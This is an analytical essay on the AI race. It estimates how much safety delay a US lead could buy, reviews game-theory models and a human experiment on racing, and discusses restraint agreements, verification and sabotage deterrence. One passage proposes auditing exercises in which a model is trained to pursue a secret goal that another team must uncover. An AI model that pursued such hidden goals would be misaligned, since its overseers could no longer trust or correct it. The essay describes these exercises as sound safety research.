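| Greenblatt's Plan B | 12 to 36 | 5% to 14% | 11% to 75% |
| Greenblatt's time after AI can take over safety work | Over 36 | Under 5% | Under 25% |
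| Plan A | About 120 | 1% | 3% to 8% |

No American company could carry out even the shortest version of Plan C alone. The United States as a whole could, but its lead would probably fall short of Amodei's year, especially if it kept some in reserve. If it held back two months, it would have two to seven months to spend.

Slowing down gradually does not make up for too short a lead, because it only spreads the same delay over more months. Multiplying the months of lead by the speed-up from AI would count that speed-up twice, because Greenblatt's figures for a pause already assume that AI is helping.

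The available delay would be longer if Chinese progress depended heavily on American progress. If half of it did, a lead of four to nine months would allow a delay of at most 8 to 18 months, which overlaps with Amodei's extra year or two. Anthropic hopes the United States can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would match Amodei's range, but only if the country used all of it for safety. The upper end of that lead also depends on more than chip controls.

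Rules that slow every American developer would have to fit within the same limit unless China slowed down too. Amodei supports one such rule, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable AI model to improve future ones. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of almost all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which favors a longer delay, and Lifland says they are highly uncertain. Even a 5-month delay is less than half of the extra year Amodei wants, so he would need other measures or a much longer waiting period.

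### Evidence that could narrow the range

Researchers could get a better idea of how hard alignment is by having one team train a model to pursue a secret goal and another team try to find and remove it without knowing what it was. The time the second team took would give a rough value for *W*. The teams could then repeat the exercise with more capable models. If the time rose sharply with each generation, the estimates of a few months would look too short.

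These exercises could also measure how much AI speeds up the work, if some teams used it and others didn't. The measured time would have to include the time people spend checking the results. Somebody has to think of each hidden fault, so success would be weaker evidence about kinds of faults that nobody has imagined.

No experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable, but people could say what number they mean by "very small". In the simple model, each tenfold reduction in risk takes 3.3 halvings. If each halving takes a year, reducing risk to 0.1% takes over three years longer than reducing it to 1%.

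## Whether a leader has reason to spend its lead

A leader with enough time to make its systems safer may still prefer to keep its lead. It alone would lose sales and influence by slowing down, but its rivals and the public would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. Economists and philosophers analyse this choice with game theory, working out what each side will do if it pursues its own interests and expects the others to do the same. They look for an equilibrium, an outcome in which no side can do better by changing only its own choice.

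In several of these games, a selfish leader spends its lead on safety when it thinks the danger of racing outweighs what it would lose to its rival. It is more willing to do so if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. The games use invented or roughly estimated numbers, so they are better for finding the direction of each factor's effect than for predicting what a company will do.

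### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everybody.

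A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Winning is therefore worth almost *s* − *D* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The two are equal when

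*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* = *D* / *e*.

This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give for teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader were any safer, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake, and if the leader were any less safe, it would be taking more risk than it needed to win. When *D* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe without giving the follower a reason to do this.

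With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up, so winning would be worth 0.2 to it. Losing is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to try. The leader wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.24 it would get from losing. The leader's extra caution would therefore raise the chance of disaster to about 70%.

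Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would let this leader choose complete safety. When the teams are level, *D* is 0 and the winner takes no precautions.

More teams usually raise the chance of disaster, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The table gives the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.6, calculated with the paper's formulas.

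| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 17% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 58% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 48% | 72% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that can see a rival close behind knows it must give up safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risks. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the model's other settings. It can be safer for teams to know only their own capability, rather than their rivals' too, when they are more hostile to each other or when cutting corners on safety gains them less.

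Each team in this game chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Enmity is capped at 1, so no team considers a disaster worse than the worst possible defeat.

### When the leader pauses and the follower sprints

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models a race in which a disaster can be much worse than losing. It comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In the game, two countries each choose to pause, which carries no risk, or to race. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The researchers chose 15% after looking at surveys of AI experts.

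The outcome depends on how bad the countries think a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both race if they think it would be only slightly bad, and both pause if they think it would be terrible. For some values in between, each country pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise. There is also a range in which the leader pauses while the follower races, which the preprint calls Subversion.

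The next table shows, for each size of lead, how bad a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of the value of winning, for a country to pause. The figures come from the formulas in the preprint's appendix, using its settings for a winner-takes-all race.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader does |
|---|---|---|
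| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 95% | Any cost | 3.9 |

A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win without the extra risk, but makes the follower less willing, because it will probably lose if it pauses. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning and both countries think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader pauses and the follower races.

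That follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. The leader's pause still lowers the risk of catastrophe, from 15% if both countries raced to about 6% if only the follower races. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader that was too careful raised the risk from 50% to 70%. The results differ because their follower can cut its safety as far as it needs to, while a racing country here always takes the same 15% risk. A leader deciding whether to pause alone therefore needs to know both whether its rival would race and how reckless it would become.

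Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause becomes easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when the countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible. They argue that governments' fear of losing control has been growing, but accept that room for a pause is currently limited. The gap between the countries in their game cannot be converted into months.

### Letting a rival catch up

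In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that level, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together.

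A leader spends its lead in this game by slowing or stopping while the follower races to catch up. Once they are level, both firms advance only as fast as safety research does. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. The leader gives up its whole lead, and in return the follower slows down too.

Pacing lasts only if the danger is great enough. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and *β* the rate at which they fall with its rival's. Two racing firms advance 1 − *g* faster than two pacing firms, so their profits grow (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) faster. Whether pacing lasts depends on how this difference in profit growth compares with the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing.

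| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. One of the paper's examples sets *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, which puts the range's limits at 0.5 and 1, and uses an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader begins slightly ahead, at exactly the level safety research can handle. It does best to slow down if the follower will pace after catching up. If the follower will keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing, so it races for a gain of 1.5%.

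Whether a leader pauses depends on its starting point, even when it expects its rival to cooperate later. If its capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave it in danger for too long, so it races on indefinitely. If its capabilities are only somewhat beyond that level, it may race a little further before it pauses. This suggests that a selfish leader becomes harder to persuade the longer it waits. But safety research in this game moves at a fixed speed, which rules out the main argument for pausing late, that better AI could speed up the research.

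The firms also care only about their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if their managers gave any weight to the harm a disaster would do to others.

### Why hidden capability makes pacing harder

A leader that lets its rival catch up needs to know what the rival has built, which is hard when developers keep new models in-house for weeks or months before releasing them.

Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their game. Each firm can see only the models its rival has deployed, so a firm can race secretly for the length of the delay before its rival responds. If the delay is *L*, the cheating firm gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo that lead. The cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

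The length of the delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is short enough. How short it must be depends heavily on the danger. At lower levels they cannot sustain pacing however short the delay is, and at higher levels they can sustain it whatever the delay. The following figures apply the paper's formula to the growth and discount rates in its example, assuming a constant hazard whenever the firms go beyond what safety research can handle. The unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to multiply its profits about sevenfold while its rival stands still.

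| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units |

Cutting the hazard by a third shortens the longest tolerable delay to about a seventh of its length. Companies that are only moderately worried would therefore need to see each other's unreleased models almost immediately. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators working inside the companies could make this possible.

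*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows that more openness does not always help. In its model, firms can't restart after they stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which the danger of going further outweighs the profit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop as well. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

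The firms may also suspect that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When this suspicion is strong, they always race to disaster, and when it is weak, two reasonable firms rarely do. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make disaster more likely, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is worthwhile again.

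### How much of the race is a contest for first place

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) asks why companies would race even though a catastrophe would destroy them too. In Gan's model, three companies start from the same point, when AI can automate programming. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, until its AI outperforms the best human scientists. Companies that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys all three.

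Most of the starting figures come from the AI Futures Project or are assumptions. The companies begin with 50% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, finish in 18 months, and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Computing power doubles every six months. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
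|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint value | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A racing company will delay another month only if doing so reduces the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience, or the preference for earlier profits, accounts for 0.25 points of this threshold. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

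That breakdown may overstate the contest's importance. Gan sets the contest's strength so that racing companies spend exactly 50% of their computing power on capability research, which means the contest accounts for whatever the other two motives don't. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which motive one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the risk from racing and the risk under a common rule. If each company already counted all the harm its own research might cause, the contest would account for only 39%. The average of these two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

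If one company alone cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Companies also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety.

Gan finds that the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, since none could then get ahead. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign followers, an effect the game leaves out.

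### What a six-month lead is worth to its owner

Gan's model assumes the companies start level, but his payoff formula can be used to estimate roughly what a leader loses by spending its lead. A company six months ahead of two level rivals has a 44% chance of winning the prize, and if it lets them catch up, its chance falls to 33%. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times what every surviving company keeps whether or not it wins. If its rivals don't change speed, the leader gives up about 15% of its expected value, including the loss from finishing six months later.

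Spending the lead is then worthwhile only if it makes the company at least about 18% more likely to avoid a catastrophe, for example by raising its chance from 60% to 71%. If the company thinks the risk is below 15%, the delay can't be worthwhile, because even removing the risk entirely would raise its chance of avoiding a catastrophe by less than 18%.

Greenblatt guesses that a year's pause would cut the risk from 40% to 20%. At the same rate, a six-month pause would cut it to about 28%, just below the 29% at which the leader breaks even. This assumes that the leader's caution reduces the whole risk. In Gan's game, it reduces only the risk from the leader's own systems, so a leader that cared only about its own stake would probably keep racing.

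### People playing the race

Real decision-makers may not calculate like this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play companies in an online race. Of the participants, 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Players competed in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know which round would be the last.

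Players earned points in each round:

| Player's choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. Every Unsafe choice also increased the chance of a setback, in which a winning or tied player lost everything. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game.

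Even in the most dangerous version of the game, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would get 59 points each. If one of them always chose Unsafe, that player would win but expect only about 12 points. If that player chose Unsafe just once, they could expect about 99. Each player therefore gained by choosing Unsafe slightly more often than the other.

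The experiment did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players imitated their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

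Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the effect disappeared and the estimate was slightly in the other direction, so a lead gained by cutting corners may not make the leader more careful.

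The rules could also explain part of the pattern. A setback affected only players who won or tied, so anyone certain to lose could choose Unsafe without risk and earn more points in every round. A developer trailing in a real AI race could not escape a catastrophe by coming second. The players also had little money at stake and no colleagues or regulators to answer to, and each race had only two sides.

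In a later study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game and followed more extreme strategies than people did. A company might therefore get more one-sided advice on racing from an AI system than from its own managers.

### Where the games disagree

In all these games, restraint is harder when winning matters more. In those that vary the number of companies, danger also increases with more companies, apart from a few cases in which each company knows only its own capability. The results are less consistent on the effect of a bigger lead.

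For Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead allows more safety. For Roussel and colleagues, it makes the leader more careful and the follower more reckless, so the risk depends on how often the follower wins. The leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* uses its lead to secure a rival's cooperation, but it may delay this or never do it. None of the games includes a leader that grows complacent and stops looking for danger because nobody is close behind. The closest result is Gan's finding that companies speed up when safety research improves.

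The games also seem to give different results about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, seeing rivals' hidden models helps firms pace themselves, because they can respond to what they see. In a race where everyone chooses once, learning that a rival is close only adds pressure. When firms keep making choices, the same knowledge lets a firm slow down, confident that it will notice if its rival doesn't. A leader should therefore want its rivals to see that it has slowed down, and may have reason not to reveal its position until they can respond by slowing down too.

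### What the games leave out

A leak after the leader has chosen its safety level can make it worthwhile for the follower to try to win. Suppose the leader in the earlier example is 0.3 ahead and has therefore chosen a safety level of 0.5, and a thief then gives the follower half of that lead. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.35, which is better for it than the payoff of 0.2 it would get from losing. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 65%. A leader that expects leaks would choose less safety from the start, so better security both protects the lead and lets the leader choose more safety.

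In these games, each company or country is a single player with one set of interests. Investors may withdraw their money from a company that slows down, which could leave it short of funds before its rivals catch up. Gan leaves out the revenue companies earn from customers along the way, so his results don't show whether sales of existing models could pay for a long delay. Roussel and colleagues note that elections give politicians reasons to act against their country's long-term interest.

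Most of the games also assume that everyone knows who is ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's measured lead was 1.7 months, with a margin of error about twice that. Two companies this close could both believe they were behind, so neither would think it had a lead to spend. Roussel and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty to make a pause more stable, as Armstrong and colleagues found. The experiment gives some reason to expect the opposite, if people who feel they are behind take more risks.

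The players also agree about how dangerous the technology is, but real developers don't. By the arithmetic above, a selfish leader that shared Greenblatt's 40% estimate of the risk might just break even by spending a six-month lead. If its estimate were 8%, roughly the figure he attributes to Anthropic's leaders, it would lose by spending the lead even if the delay removed all the risk. Two companies with the same lead and the same motives could therefore make opposite choices, and neither could safely assume that the other would choose as it did.

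## Using a lead to bring followers into an agreement

A leader can also use its lead to bargain for a restraint agreement, in which competing developers or states limit AI development on shared terms. Such an agreement could give everyone years for safety work, whereas a leader working alone has only until its rivals catch up. In late 2026, the American lead over China was only four to nine months. A large lead gives the follower more reason to sign but gives the leader less, and it also tempts the leader to demand terms that the follower would later break.

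### What a follower has to believe

The leader has five main levers, and each depends on a different belief.

| Lever | What the follower must believe |
|---|---|
| A share in the benefits of advanced AI | The leader will still pay when it no longer needs the follower's cooperation |
| Access to chips, models or trade | It can't soon get the same things without signing |
| The prospect of losing the race | It will lose, and losing would be worse than the terms on offer |
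| A pause by the leader | The pause is real and costs the leader something |
| The threat of sabotage | The leader will attack its AI projects if it refuses, but not if it signs |

A promise to share the benefits is hard to believe, because most of them would arrive after the leader had built very powerful AI, when the follower could not punish a broken promise. Chips are a safer bargain for the follower, since the leader can deliver them month by month and stop if the follower cheats, but they leave the follower stronger if the agreement collapses. The leader can cut off access to its models more easily than it can take back chips, though the follower could distil the models in the meantime.

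The leader can also threaten to take something away. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get limits that bind both countries. For the threat to work, China would have to believe that the United States would accept its own losses from the disruption.

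The prospect of losing puts little pressure on a follower that expects the race to last for decades. Kyle Chan of Brookings writes that Chinese companies and policymakers believe runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because they have less computing power and see slower progress. He adds in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies are trying to speed up to narrow the gap.

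A pause can show that the leader is serious, because a government that only wanted to win would not give up months of its lead. But the follower must be able to tell a real pause from a halt in public releases while work continues in-house.

### A coalition that gets ahead first

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get clearly ahead in powerful AI and bargain from that position. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, the coalition would secure its supply chain, grow quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually prefer those benefits to competing. Aschenbrenner proposed the same year that the United States wait until it was clearly going to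 win, then promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued against this strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He said people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition to build it a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one finishes. If he is right, the coalition would offer its agreement only after taking the risk that the agreement was meant to prevent. Under his alternative, which doesn't require a lead, the United States and China would each impose binding safety standards on their own companies, because neither government wants to lose control to AI. They would then press other countries to do the same.

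Carlsmith also worries that restraint could help authoritarian governments gain lasting power, and he thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a leader could control the AI that gives it such an advantage. The leader would need that control to have anything to offer followers, and with it could offer generous terms from a position of strength.

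### Amodei's steps with China

Amodei's June 2026 essay still called for a coalition that shares supply chains and denies adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps. Aditya Sinha, a columnist in The New Indian Express, describes this step as a ladder with four levels. The first is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei called an agreement on a full pause "unlikely".

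The lowest level requires much less of China than the 2024 strategy did, since China could ban AI-assisted bioweapons and go on competing. It also doesn't depend on an American lead, because an engineered disease would threaten both countries. The lead matters more at the upper levels, where both sides slow down, but Amodei won't offer China access to chips, an obvious incentive, in return for an agreement. He wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", and in November he wrote that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

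Sinha argues that this approach gives China the wrong incentive. He uses the game by Roussel and colleagues in which the leader pauses while the follower races. The follower stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when it has fewer chips. The game's figures support him, because a follower that is further behind must fear a catastrophe more before it will join a pause. Evidence of dangerous incidents might therefore do more than chip controls to bring China to an agreement. By Sinha's count, the September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

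### Pausing first

The AI Futures Project would seek an agreement much earlier. Its Plan A, the ten-year slowdown described in *AI 2040*, depends on a joint US-Chinese regulatory regime, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan's linchpin.

Neither country has to give up economic growth for an agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that growth in the scenario still roughly doubles every year, so a follower could become rich from AI without winning the race. However, only 8% of Americans in the scenario do paid work by the mid-2030s, and a Chinese government worried about unrest might not welcome such rapid change.

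In the scenario, the international agreement comes before any serious regulation at home. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to regulate American companies first and have other countries join later. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume research only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Under this fallback, Plan B, the United States would advance as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

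Pausing first puts the Americans under time pressure. Suppose their lead is seven months and China keeps advancing at the same speed. Six months of inconclusive talks would leave the Americans one month ahead, so China could gain by prolonging the negotiations. The American government could limit this risk by renewing its pause one month at a time, and only while China was taking matching steps.

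Lifland would also accept a stricter treaty, which he calls Plan S. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below the estimated computing used to train GPT-4. It would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

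A complete halt is simpler to run than Plan A because nobody has to decide which new systems are safe enough to build. But Carlsmith considers the lack of any way to approve safe systems a serious flaw. He thinks governments are less likely to join an arrangement that gives them no way to resume development, and he doubts that a halt could last for decades.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states could be restrained without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking it and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction,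 after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat works only if the follower can detect the leader's project in time and stop it, and if the leader believes the follower will do so. Carlsmith sees some promise in the idea because it could grow out of existing rivalries without much coordination. But he thinks it would be dangerously unstable, since it would fail once a country could defend its projects. Better AI might provide that defence, which would give the follower a reason to attack while it still could.

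It would also be hard to agree on what justifies an attack. Developers improve their systems a little at a time, so there may be no clear moment at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips but leave researchers with what they had learned, so they could start again elsewhere.

Sabotage may be more useful as a backstop for an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that its members could build their approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack. Each side would then know it could stop the other if the agreement broke down.

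### Does a larger lead make agreement more likely?

Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it knows it can't win. Critics reply that a leader who expects to win will not stop, and that a follower will not accept permanent inferiority. An example from Carlsmith's essay helps show how both claims could be true.

In a hypothetical race to superintelligence, two countries each believe that their own system would carry a 50% risk of human extinction and their rival's a 60% risk. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. A country does better to rush if its rival is rushing, but if its rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk and may not be worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides do best if they cooperate, but each has reason to cooperate only if it expects the other to.

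Adding a lead to the example shows what each country would demand from an agreement. Suppose a country values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 50, and extinction at 0 (these values are invented). If it has a 90% chance of winning, the expected value of racing is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 47. An agreement that still carries a 10% risk of extinction must offer it a future worth at least 52, since 0.9 × 52 is about 47. The table gives this minimum for three positions in the race and repeats the calculation for governments that think racing is much less dangerous.

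| Chance of winning the race | Minimum demand with Carlsmith's risks | Minimum demand if racing carries a 5% risk and the agreement none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52 | 90 |
| 50% | 39 | 71 |
| 10% | 26 | 52 |

A larger lead makes the follower accept less and the leader demand more, but with Carlsmith's risks, the two demands add up to 78 whether the race is even or one-sided. The lead therefore affects only how the two sides divide what an agreement provides. If an agreement can provide up to 150, the combined total for the winner and loser of a race if they survived, it can meet both demands with up to 72 left over.

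The governments' view of the danger matters far more. If both put the risk of racing at 5%, their demands add up to about 142, leaving little to bargain over. If each also believes it has a 60% chance of winning, the demands reach 152 and no agreement is possible. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Leaders who think this way will demand a lot unless they also fear the technology.

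A follower that signs may still cheat. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning and accepts terms worth 30. It expects 27 from the agreement and 23 from racing, so it signs. But if it could race in secret and win, it would expect 50. If inspectors caught it, the open race would resume and it would expect 23 again. So it has reason to cheat unless inspectors catch it at least 85% of the time.

If the leader offered terms worth 50 instead, a 19% chance of getting caught would be enough. A leader that uses its advantage to impose harsh terms therefore needs far better inspections than one that offers terms the follower would not want to lose. This is a practical reason to take Salib's point about permanent second place seriously.

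### What inspectors have to show

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. Making the best ones depends on a few companies, including ASML, which builds the machines, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, confirm where they are, and measure how much computing they do. They would also need access to the data centres, because training a more capable AI can look the same from outside as answering customers' questions.

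Counting chips becomes less useful over time because researchers find ways to do more with each one. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. If a secret project has a fraction *c* of a paused leader's computing power and halving takes *H* months, it matches the leader after

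*H* × log₂(1 / *c*) months.

| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

These figures assume the project starts with the leader's methods and research continues at its usual speed. A pause would probably slow research by taking away chips for experiments, but AI researchers could speed it up. At the central rate, a secret project would need only about 1/33,000 of the leader's computing power to match it by the end of a ten-year agreement. An agreement that long would therefore have to restrict research as well, or lower its computing limits as methods improved.

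Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Carlsmith thinks an agreement based on computing power could give its members reasonable confidence for at least a few years. But he warns that a surveillance system able to find every secret research project would itself be frightening.

The leader's advantage makes verification harder for both sides. If its methods are seven months ahead at the central rate, each of its hidden chips does about 1.8 times as much useful work as one of the follower's. The follower would therefore want inspectors to be able to detect smaller numbers of hidden chips in the leader's country than in its own. It would also worry about models the leader had built but not released.

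The leader risks losing its secrets, because inspectors might need to study its training methods to judge whether its next system is safe. A national regulator can keep one company's secrets from another, but Carlsmith doubts that the United States would trust an international body with Chinese staff to do the same. Leaks would also help secret projects, which would shorten the time the agreement could safely last. If the leader shared its methods outright, it would give up its research lead, which is a much bigger concession than pausing.

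Governments have dealt with this problem by limiting only what they could check. As Sinha points out, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The later ban on biological weapons had no effective inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Amodei offers the SALT arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for his speed limit, but those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count. Nobody has an equivalent way to measure how fast an AI company is improving its own systems.

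### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI unofficially for years. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. According to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), these discussions helped prepare the first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

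In May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, made a new official dialogue urgent. They also noted that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing to help make bioweapons. An American leader therefore has reason to want better safeguards in Chinese models, however far behind those models are.

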